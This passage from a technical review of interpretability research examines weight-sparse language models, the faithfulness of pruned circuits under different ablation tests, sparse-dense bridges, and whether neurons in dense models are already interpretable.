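Suppose the original loss is 2.0000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.0010. If restoring the weight where the rule is true brings the loss down to 2.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.0009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.9, above the required 0.75. The real "import or from" rule did better, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0.

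A rule that is always true would also get a perfect score, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text. A rule that picked places at random could then score at most about 0.5. They chose the best rule using one piece of text and tested it on others. Under the strictest measure, a weight passed only if its average score on ten new pieces of text was high enough and reliably better than that of an uninterpretable weight.

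They applied this to the feed-forward layers of four models: one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M, a small dense model trained on varied text. These are the percentages of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new piece of text | Ten new pieces, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
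| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract reports 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which is higher than the strict results. Replacing the language model that wrote the rules changed the percentages by up to 30 points, so none of them is a fixed property of the network. But the four models ranked in the same order regardless of which language model wrote the rules or what score counted as passing.

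Drori's two models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and training text. About six times as many weights passed the strict test in the sparse model as in the dense one. This is good evidence that sparse training made individual weights easier to describe, but it isn't evidence that the dense model lacks interpretable parts. If a dense network stores features as directions that involve many neurons, we wouldn't expect any single weight to have a clear role. The dense models' scores were also noisier, because very few of their weights had a large effect on their own.

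### The unexplained majority

Even in the sparse models, 85% and 90% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that most parameters in these networks have an explanation, but they count the zeros as explained. In a network where 99% of the weights are zero, explaining 15% of the rest raises the explained share from 99% to 99.15%. The zeros make the network easier to trace, but counting them doesn't explain what the nonzero weights do.

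Some failures come from the rules, which can use only nearby tokens and can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best score was −0.98 when the rules could use only the current token, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the rules could also use tokens up to eight positions back. A weight whose role depends on something a hundred tokens earlier would still fail.

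Other weights have effects too small for the test to measure reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in Drori's sparse model that responds to verbs of speech and has 86 nonzero input weights. They analysed the 20 with the largest effects, because the other 66 were too weak to measure individually. But if each of those 66 changes the neuron's input slightly in the same direction, removing all of them could change the output even though removing any one does almost nothing.

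But only about a quarter of the sparse models' high-impact weights passed, and weak effects can't explain most of the failures among them. The weights that failed might each have a single role that the rules couldn't capture, or several unrelated roles, as polysemantic neurons do. The test can't distinguish these cases, but allowing richer rules would help, since weights with one complicated role should start to pass, while weights with several roles should need a list of separate rules.

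Passing the test also leaves a lot unexplained, because a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it does. The rules still revealed details that a label for the whole neuron would miss. Some weights make the speech neuron respond to "said" and "whispered", while others suppress it on "thought" and "believed". In Gao and colleagues' model, a neuron that appears to detect digits has nine input weights, several of which respond to numbers of different lengths.

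### Fewer edges without clearer neurons

In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) looked for similar benefits in a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang started from a trained dense model rather than training a sparse one from the start, removed weights that were small or received weak inputs, and trained the remaining ones for two more passes through the images. Zhang then used a version of Gao and colleagues' pruning to find circuits for recognising 100 of the classes.

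| | Dense | 10% of weights removed | 70% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the whole model | 83.7% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Edges in the average circuit | 32.4% | 34.2% | 12.9% |
| Nodes in the average circuit | 29.0% | 36.4% | 41.6% |
| SAE reconstruction error | 0.0075 | 0.0404 | 0.0594 |

With 70% of the weights removed, circuits had about 2.5 times fewer edges but used more nodes. The pruning alone may explain the reduction in edges. If the percentages are shares of the dense model's edges, as they appear to be, then the sparse model has only 30% of those edges left, and its average circuit uses about 43% of what remains, compared with 32% for the dense model's circuit. Both circuits are also far larger than the 12-node circuit that closes a string.

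The neurons didn't become clearer either. Zhang measured how well each important neuron separated one class from the others, how consistently it responded within a class, and how widely its responses were spread across classes. None of these measures improved consistently as more weights were removed, for neurons or for SAE latents. But the measures use class names rather than simpler concepts, so a neuron that responded only to stripes would look polysemantic, because zebras, tigers and some shirts all have them.

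Zhang also tested maps that mark which pixels the model relied on. Revealing the most important pixels first should raise the model's confidence quickly, and removing them first should lower it quickly. The model with 70% of its weights removed had a worse score for revealing pixels than the model with 10% removed (0.663 versus 0.703), but a better score for removing them (0.175 versus 0.201, where lower is better).

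Some of the differences from the dense model probably don't come from sparsity. More than half of the increase in nodes and SAE error, and most of the loss in accuracy, had already appeared when only 10% of the weights were gone. Removing so few unimportant weights shouldn't have such a large effect. A more likely cause is the extra training, which the dense model apparently didn't receive. Zhang also chose the SAE's settings to suit the dense model. Doubling the number of active latents cut the error of the sparsest model's SAE by almost half.

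These results don't contradict Gao and colleagues', because the networks differ in ways that should matter. Zhang's networks kept 300 times as large a share of their weights as the sparsest language models did, and had little time to reorganise. They also stayed the same width, whereas Gao and colleagues could add neurons as they removed connections, which made more neurons available to represent the features. Removing connections from a network of fixed width leaves the same number of features sharing the same neurons. Zhang's study does show that a low edge count can't substitute for checking whether the units have clear meanings.

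### A sparse GPT-2

In a third study, of language models, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Gao and colleagues' method to train a network the size of GPT-2 small at a similar level of sparsity from the beginning. The network kept about a third of the weights in its layers, or 27 million. The paper, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, compares this method with one that needs less compute because it starts from the already trained GPT-2.

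Yan and colleagues replace each weight matrix W with a product AB of two sparse matrices. Suppose four inputs each affect four outputs by the same amount. Connecting them directly takes 16 weights, but eight are enough if all four inputs feed one intermediate unit, which feeds all four outputs. Yan and colleagues build circuits from these intermediate units. Replacing all 48 matrices in GPT-2's layers gave a loss of 3.90, and further training of the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. The model trained to be sparse had the same number of nonzero weights and a loss of 3.45.

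The factorised model needed less than 1% as much training text, not counting the text GPT-2 had already been trained on. As with the models adapted to an SAE, the further training changed GPT-2, so the circuits are those of the modified model.

Yan and colleagues then looked for circuits in both models on four tasks. On two of them, comparing numbers and choosing the right pronoun, the models needed similar numbers of edges. On the other two, removing the sparsely trained model's circuits hardly affected its preference for the right answer, or even strengthened it, so these circuits were not necessary. The factorised model's circuits passed this test of necessity on all four tasks.

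This failure could have several causes. The model had far more connections than Gao and colleagues' sparsest ones, and Yan and colleagues turned off the additional sparsity in its activations. They also chose units by their estimated effect on the answer, which had found much larger circuits than learned pruning in Gao and colleagues' tests. The model may contain small, necessary circuits that this search missed, or it may have several routes to the same answer. Running learned pruning on the same model would help distinguish these possibilities.

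## Intervention tests of the extracted circuits

The small circuits Gao and colleagues found passed ablation tests of both sufficiency and necessity. A circuit can pass both tests and still misdescribe the model, because pruning searches over an enormous number of subsets, and some of them do the task in a way the full model doesn't.

### How removing units can create a mechanism

Suppose a model must choose between "she" and "he" after a name. Let g be 1 for a female name and −1 for a male one, and let three units add to the score for "she" over "he":

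a = g, b = 3g, c = −3g

Units b and c cancel, so the full model's score is g. A score s gives "she" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). This table shows what happens for a female name when we keep some units and set the others to zero. (Each unit averages zero over an even mix of names, so mean ablation gives the same results.)

| Units kept | Score | Probability of "she" |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1 | 0.73 |
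| a | 1 | 0.73 |
| b | 3 | 0.95 |
| c | −3 | 0.05 |
| a and c | −2 | 0.12 |

A search for the smallest circuit that meets Gao and colleagues' usual target, a probability of about 0.86, would reject unit a and return unit b, which does better alone than the whole model. Unit b also passes the necessity test, since removing it from the full model reverses the answers. But "b chooses the pronoun" is a poor account of this model, because unit c cancels everything b contributes. Rescaling the output scores, as Gao and colleagues did after pruning, would let unit a pass too, but wouldn't favour it over unit b. A search for a circuit that gives the wrong pronoun would return unit c, with accuracy that looks just as impressive.

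### Drori's replication

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which Drori published in February 2026, looks for this problem in real sparse models. Drori trained two-layer language models on two billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, and in the other three between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero. Drori then pruned them for three tasks:

- Choose "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "when leo ran to the beach,".
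- Choose "him" or "her" to refer back to the first of two names, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged".
- End a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The original finding mostly held up. At the same task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues reported a sixteenfold difference in edges. The circuits also looked interpretable. One contained a node that was positive when the first name was female and lowered the score for "him".

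Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. The correct next word was "is" after a prompt with a male name and "when" after one with a female name, so "when leo went to the woods," had to continue with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of over 95% for the "correct" word. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

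The model already represents the gender of names, but the nonsense circuit had to connect gender to two unrelated words. A small circuit with a low loss is therefore weak evidence that the full model makes the connection the circuit describes. As Drori says, the threefold difference in size is somewhat reassuring. It also suggests using nonsense tasks as a baseline, since the circuit for a real task should at least be much smaller.

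Some pruned circuits also left out important steps. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pronoun circuit kept that head's value channels but none of its queries or keys, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels responded strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. In a seven-token prompt, the head passes on a seventh of the name's value, which has the right sign but is much weaker. Someone who read this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, although the head does locate it in the full model.

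The same node could also play different roles in the two versions of a model. Drori gives three examples:

- One node was negative on female names in the pruned model, but positive on male names in the full one.
- A node that tracked the gender of the first name in the pruned model didn't depend on that name at the last token of the full model, where it would have to affect the answer.
- A node that separated questions from statements in the pruned model didn't do so in the full model.

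The node that responds to names is the mildest case, because it distinguishes male from female names in both the pruned and full models. The labels of the other two nodes describe information that the nodes don't carry in the full model, so the pruned circuit's explanation of how they affect the answer can't be right. Checking this only requires running both models on the same prompts and comparing activations.

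### Generalisation to same-gender names

The most informative test used the task with two names. Drori pruned only on prompts where the names had opposite genders, as with Rita and Alex. Two rules give the right answer on every such prompt. The good rule is to match the first name's gender, and the bad rule is to choose the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. If Mia replaced Alex, the good rule would still give "her", but the bad rule would give "him".

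Counting only "him" and "her", the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones. The bad rule would have scored close to zero on same-gender prompts, so the model must have relied mainly on the first name.

Drori ran the pruning 100 times on this model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data, and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15 on opposite-gender prompts. Many of these gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they had found only the bad rule. Others generalised much better. Meeting the loss target therefore did not distinguish the circuits that followed the model's main rule from those that reversed it.

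The full model may contain a weak version of the bad rule. Suppose the first name adds 1.77 to the score of the matching pronoun, and the second name adds 0.32 to the score of the pronoun that doesn't match it. On opposite-gender prompts these add up to 2.09, a probability of 89%. On same-gender prompts they partly cancel, leaving 1.45, or 81%. A model with a strong good rule and a weak bad one could therefore produce both of the full model's scores. Pruning would then have selected a real but minor influence and made it look like the whole mechanism, but Drori's results don't show whether this happened.

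Even tiny networks commonly have multiple circuits for one behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on essentially the coin task, deciding whether two inputs differ. They enumerated its circuits and found 85 that did the task perfectly. They also tested two algorithms, one of which combines "a without b" with "b without a", as the sparse coin network does. For each algorithm, they looked for neurons whose activations they could swap between inputs and get exactly the effects the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly in multiple places in the network, 159 in all. So even a successful intervention on internal variables may not single out one explanation.

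At least one pruned circuit has passed a generalisation test. If, as Gao and colleagues propose, it counts brackets by averaging, the signal should become too weak in a very long list. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists. This is much better evidence for their account than a low loss on the prompts used for pruning, although a researcher had also refined the circuit by hand.

Passing an intervention test doesn't prove that an extracted circuit uses the network's true variables. In an online discussion of transcoders, Georg Lange points out that two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. We couldn't tell these models apart by testing their outputs.

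### The effect of layer normalisation

Drori identified one reason so few nodes can be enough. Before the output, a transformer divides its activation vector by the vector's size, a step called layer normalisation. Pruning removes most contributions to the vector and makes it smaller, so normalisation scales up whatever is left.

Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 to a vector in the direction that favours the correct answer, for a total of 2, and the rest of the vector is perpendicular to that direction and has length 10. The whole vector has length 10.2, so the correct direction's share, its component divided by the vector's length, is 2/10.2, or 0.20. Now suppose pruning keeps two of the 20 nodes and reduces the perpendicular part to 0.4. The component in the correct direction falls to 0.2, but the vector's length falls to 0.45, so the share rises to 0.45. The two remaining nodes now have more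 than twice the effect that all 20 had. Dividing by the original length instead would give them a share of 0.02.

Drori tested this by freezing the scale. For each batch of prompts, the pruned model used the scale factors from a normal run of the full model instead of its own. The circuits needed to reach any given loss became much larger, so the small circuits had depended heavily on the extra scaling.

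Freezing didn't reliably produce the right rule, though. With the scale frozen, circuits did better on same-gender prompts for the model in the generalisation test, which was 3,072 channels wide, but worse for a model 1,024 channels wide. Drori found this surprising and suggests luck may be partly responsible. The pruning settings were tuned once for each model and task and then used in all 100 runs, so one unlucky choice could have affected every run. Drori still thinks freezing is the right procedure.

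### The pruning method and the sparse models

Drori argues that these failures show a flaw in the pruning method but provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. A sparse model might contain a clean circuit for each task even if this method often misses it. The flaw isn't specific to sparse models, since units can cancel each other out in a dense model too.

Tests that leave most of the model intact avoid part of the problem. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time and found that sparse models, including one of Drori's, passed more often. That result can't come from removing many units whose effects happened to cancel. But removing one weight may do nothing if another provides the same information.

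Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, also tested a prediction on an intact sparse model. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs, some of which needed one rule and some a combination of rules. In a model with 75% of its weights forced to zero, they removed the nodes that appeared in the circuit for a combination but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on the combinations fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. As predicted from the circuits, these nodes mattered more for combining rules than for applying them separately. However, when Sheng and Fu compared smaller sets of these nodes with similar nodes from elsewhere in the circuit, the effect was more selective on some tasks than on others.

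Redundancy can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed their circuits at 20 neurons, 14 of 16 circuits preserved at least 95% of the predicted word's probability, but removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less for only 11 prompts.

### Random and adversarial ablation

In the pronoun example, units b and c look unimportant if we remove both, but not if we remove only one. A reader of Drori's post, who had seen similar failures in other work, proposed a remedy based on this. After choosing the units to keep, we would remove subsets of the others instead of all of them at once. The subsets could be random or chosen by an adversary, which is an optimisation procedure that searches for the subset whose removal does the most damage.

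If the circuit contained only b, an adversary would remove a and leave c in place, and the circuit would fail because the score would fall to 0. A circuit with only a would fail too, because leaving c without b gives a score of −2. A circuit with both a and b passes, since the score is 1 with c and 4 without it. The adversary can't show that c belongs in the circuit, because removing c only makes the right answer more likely. To detect that c belongs, we'd have to require that the model's output stay the same, not just that it stay good.

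*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses a similar requirement to define an unimportant part. We should be able to remove the part fully or partly, alone or with any other unimportant parts, without changing the output. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, learns which ones matter for each input, and tests them with random removals. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added an adversary and applied the method to a dense language model with 67 million parameters.

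They then looked for the pieces that make this model predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows its probability with two different circuits:

| Circuit | All other pieces removed | Others removed at random | Others removed by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces, found by removing all the others | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
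| 150 pieces, found using random removals and an adversary | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit looks excellent by the usual standard, but the adversary shows that it leaves out a great deal. The circuit has a sensible interpretation, in which one pathway carries the information that a princess is female and another responds to the verb "lost". It also passed a small generalisation test, giving "her" a probability of 0.895 when the prompt began with "The lady". However, according to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six pieces fail to suppress other pathways that would predict different words. Almost all six are among the most influential pieces in the larger circuit, so the short explanation is partly right but very incomplete.

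A circuit found with random removals alone had 14 pieces, and its probability also fell below 0.0005 under the adversary. Even the 150-piece circuit is incomplete, and the adversary that tested it took only four optimisation steps, so a longer search might have lowered its probability further.

We can also require too much robustness. Every unused unit adds a little noise, and a strong enough adversary can combine that noise to break a circuit we'd otherwise accept. The reader who proposed the remedy would limit this by making the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require, but they suggest basing it on the removals people are likely to make in practice.

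### What to put in place of a removed unit

Adversarial ablation changes which units we remove together, but we must also decide what replaces them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that apparently minor choices like this greatly change a circuit's score. For example, researchers had reported that a circuit in GPT-2 explained 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues explain that this figure came from ablating attention heads outside the circuit, which left all the connections between the remaining heads in place, including some outside the circuit.

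Zero ablation removes everything a unit contributes, including any constant part, while mean ablation replaces the unit with its average and so keeps the constant part. If a unit always equals 2 and the model needs that offset, only zero ablation counts the unit as important. This suggests that zero ablation should give larger circuits, and one reader of Drori's post reported that their team had generally found this. Drori usually found that it gave smaller ones, and used it for that reason. Layer normalisation may explain the difference, because zeroing can shrink the activation vector more than averaging does, which leads to extra scaling. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits, although the ordinary pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

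*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces each unit with the constant that gives the lowest loss. This produces smaller circuits with lower losses, but Drori's results are a reason not to treat small size or low loss as a sign that a circuit is faithful.

Resampling replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another input, so the circuit has to work while the rest of the network varies as usual. Replacing the activation with a constant, even the mean, removes that variation. In the pronoun example, suppose we keep b and resample a and c. If we take both from the same prompt, they still partly cancel and the answer is always right. If we choose a separate prompt for each, the score has the wrong sign a quarter of the time. Independent resampling can therefore detect a cancellation that joint resampling misses.

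The results also depend on which inputs supply the replacement activations. Gao and colleagues replaced activations with those from a paired prompt that had the opposite answer. Both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so the test did not check the part of the circuit that copies that name. Good scores were easier to get than with mean ablation, but the circuits were less complete.

Resampling can also change a comparison between models. Under mean ablation, circuits in Zhang's pruned vision transformers were slightly larger than those in the dense model. When Zhang used activations from other images instead of the mean, the circuits were still slightly larger with 70% of the weights removed, but there was no clear difference with 90% removed.

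Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests the explanation as well as the choice of units. It requires that we can replace any supposedly irrelevant unit with any value it takes on normal inputs, and exchange any two activations that the explanation treats as equivalent, without affecting the answer. For example, if we say that a node only records whether a quotation mark is single or double, then swapping its values between two strings with double marks shouldn't affect the answer, even if one value is 0.4 and the other 0.9.

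Gao and colleagues acknowledge that "mean ablation is not a perfect measure of faithfulness" and that being fully confident in the circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing. Their circuits don't fully pass that test. In early experiments, the requirement on irrelevant units alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The requirement on equivalent values held for only some tasks, as we'd expect, because the exact strength of some nodes matters.

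They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is probably true of a random set of removals, but pruning doesn't choose at random, and it will find the rare sets that help. Their necessity test doesn't rule this out either, since b passed it in the pronoun example.

| Test | What it can detect | Use on sparsely trained or pruned models |
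|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Reliance on a unit, including its constant part | Drori; Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, for single weights |
| Mean ablation | Reliance on how a unit varies | Gao and colleagues; Zhang |
| Resampling | Circuits that work only if other units are held still | Gao and colleagues, in early tests; Zhang |
| Causal scrubbing | Wrong claims about what a unit's values mean | Gao and colleagues, in part |
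| Adversarial ablation | Units that matter but cancel when removed together | Neither Gao and colleagues nor Drori |

Drori also tried to measure faithfulness directly by ablating each node, ranking the nodes by how much the loss rose, and counting how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but Drori doubts that the measure is right, because many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere, had no clear meaning, and may only keep the activations in their normal range. Drori suggests finding a better measure, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and comparing sparse and dense models again. The sixteenfold difference in edges comes from circuits that only had to pass mean ablation, and a stricter test would enlarge the circuits in both kinds of model, perhaps by different amounts.

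## Comparisons with ordinary networks, untrained networks and repeated runs

To learn about a dense network from a sparse one's circuits, we need to match the two networks' variables. Gao and colleagues tried to do this by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model. They connected the models with "bridges", which translate one model's activations into the other's.

### Bridges between a dense and a sparse model

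A bridge sits before each attention and feed-forward layer. Its encoder applies a linear map to the dense model's activations and keeps only the largest results, which should match the sparse model's activations at the same point. Its decoder maps the sparse model's activations linearly back to the dense model's. A bridge is therefore an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations.

The sparse model and the bridges train together. Besides the usual prediction loss, training reduces:

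- the error in translating activations, in both directions
- the difference in predictions between the dense model and a hybrid that starts with dense layers and finishes with sparse ones
- the same difference for a hybrid that starts with sparse layers and finishes with dense ones

A four-layer model has four attention layers and four feed-forward layers. Each of these eight could come from either model, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to combine them. Gao and colleagues trained only on combinations that switch once between the two models.

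A finished bridge can turn a change in one sparse node into a change in the dense model. Let a be the node's activation on the current prompt, a′ its activation on a similar prompt with the opposite answer, and r the node's row of the decoder, rescaled to suit the dense model. The dense activations h then become

h′ = h + s(a′ − a)r

where s sets the strength, from 0 (no change) to 1. If the node is 1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, changing double to single at full strength adds −2r to the dense activations.

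Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks with the same four-layer dense model. In the first, they chose a sparse node that records the type of quotation mark and gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark. When they moved the node to its single-mark value, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

The second task was to put a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". One sparse node was strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model a line ending in "return True" and moved the node to the value it takes on "while True". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single quotation mark had. They interpret this as a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

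So the dense model's later layers respond to the translated directions. But the two models may match only because they were trained to. Training required the sparse model to use variables that a linear map could translate into dense activations. A sparse model trained alone might have used different variables, as the coin networks did. We could check this by fitting bridges to a sparse model after training it alone.

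The translated direction might also change the dense model's answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from earlier work. Suppose one coordinate of h is 1 for double marks and −1 for single ones, but no later layer reads it. A second coordinate strongly affects the answer but is always 0. Adding 2 × (1, 1) to the activations for a single mark changes them from (−1, 0) to (1, 2). The first coordinate now has the value for a double mark and the second changes the answer, so the edit appears to succeed, even though the model must normally use a different mechanism. Bridge training rewards directions that produce the right output in the dense layers, so it could favour such a direction.

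Both steering tests also changed a single node and measured the final output, so they don't show that the connections in the sparse circuit have counterparts in the dense model. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training bridged models only on narrow but important tasks, such as refusal or deception. That would make this problem worse, because a narrower set of examples leaves more ways for two models to match.

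### An attack that also fools dense models

The bracket-counting circuit provides different evidence, because its sparse model trained without bridges. The model has to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. According to Gao and colleagues, it does this in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket writes to three entries of the residual stream.
2. An attention head in layer 2 combines these entries into one value and averages it over all the tokens so far. Its queries are nearly zero, so every token gets an equal share of its attention.
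3. A head in layer 4 compares this average with a threshold. Below the threshold, its attention goes to a sink, a fixed score that competes with the real tokens. Above it, the head raises the score for two closing brackets.

The average is the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the model gets both right. After 20 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of only 0.1, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. Extra opening brackets before a flat list should make the model mistake it for a nested one.

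Both predictions were correct. The sparse model failed on long nested lists, and after a code comment with unmatched brackets, it closed a flat list with two brackets instead of one. Dense models of similar capability also failed on the long lists. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar accuracy on ordinary prompts, because the researchers predicted the failure from the sparse circuit and no training objective had made the dense models share it.

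However, a dense model could fail on long lists for other reasons. For example, it might detect the opening brackets individually, but less reliably as the number of competing tokens grows. Adding a comment with two unmatched brackets to the 20-token nested list would help us distinguish this from averaging. The comment would raise the average from 0.1 to nearly 0.2, which should restore the right answer if the model averages, but we would not expect it to help a model that detects the list's own brackets.

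### Can we read dense networks directly?

The case for sparse training depends partly on dense networks being too tangled to interpret. Several studies from 2026 dispute this, including *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by Arora, Wu and colleagues. They point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE latents often used a feed-forward layer's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. When they used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

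Their main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They selected neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, using 300 pairs of sentences, and tested the circuits on 40 others. Let m be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m in the full model − m with everything ablated)

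If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which made the neuron circuits as small as circuits of SAE latents. Getting circuits this small also required a better way to choose the neurons. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger with a common method called integrated gradients, but the gap closed when the researchers estimated each neuron's effect with a linear approximation of the model.

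Arora and colleagues used mean ablation, so their circuits might depend on the same kind of cancellation as the pruned circuits in sparse models. They also compared only units within dense models, so their result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding of smaller circuits in sparse ones. But it does weaken the argument that finding small circuits in a dense model requires a learned dictionary.

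A small circuit may consist of neurons that nobody can interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons are interpretable too. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, another open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

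The essay describes its view as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job expanding to related text, but a stricter rater might count several jobs.

Cammarata also reexamined InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were responsible for the hard-to-interpret neurons, we'd expect the smaller networks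 to combine unrelated concepts. But the modified network, like a sparsely trained one, is a different network from the original. Cammarata found more direct evidence by retraining the original architecture and following the neurons that were hardest to interpret, which spread into related concepts.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, argues that neurons are also sparse. In a mixture-of-experts model, keeping only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. The larger models are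 therefore sparser when measured by share, but tracing a prediction in them involves many more neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) judges whether a neuron has one job by what it adds to the model's computation as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes "John" in both cases, so it has one job even though it looks polysemantic from its inputs alone.

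They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Contributing one concept at a time is an easier standard to meet than having a single trigger, because a neuron's output vector is fixed apart from its strength, so its contribution varies much less than its inputs can. A neuron could also contribute different concepts on different occasions without raising this figure, for example when its activation changes sign.

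Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, though neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. If these results hold up, sparse training may still produce smaller circuits, but we can't assume that a readable unit in a sparse model has no readable counterpart in a dense one.

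### Interference or useful computation?

Neurons can be readable even if the connections between them aren't. Suppose three input tokens write along three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and three outputs read along the same directions. Each token's effect on each output is the inner product of their directions, which is 1 for the matching output and −½ for the other two. The network may need only the three matching connections, but it has nine because they all pass through the same two dimensions. If the other six don't help its predictions, they are interference.

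*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) measures these effects in a one-layer transformer. Anthropic researchers rewrote the transformer's computation as direct connections among tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs, which turned its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. They call these connections virtual weights.

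Some of the largest virtual weights are harmful. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to any output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it. The researchers therefore score each weight on its effectiveness, an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it would raise the loss.

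Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by 0.01, which is about a 1% rise in perplexity. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, or about 7%. So most virtual weights contribute little. But in a random sample, 47.6% of them lowered the loss on average, most of them only slightly. An estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights would keep 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% would keep 99%. Even 2.4% is about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

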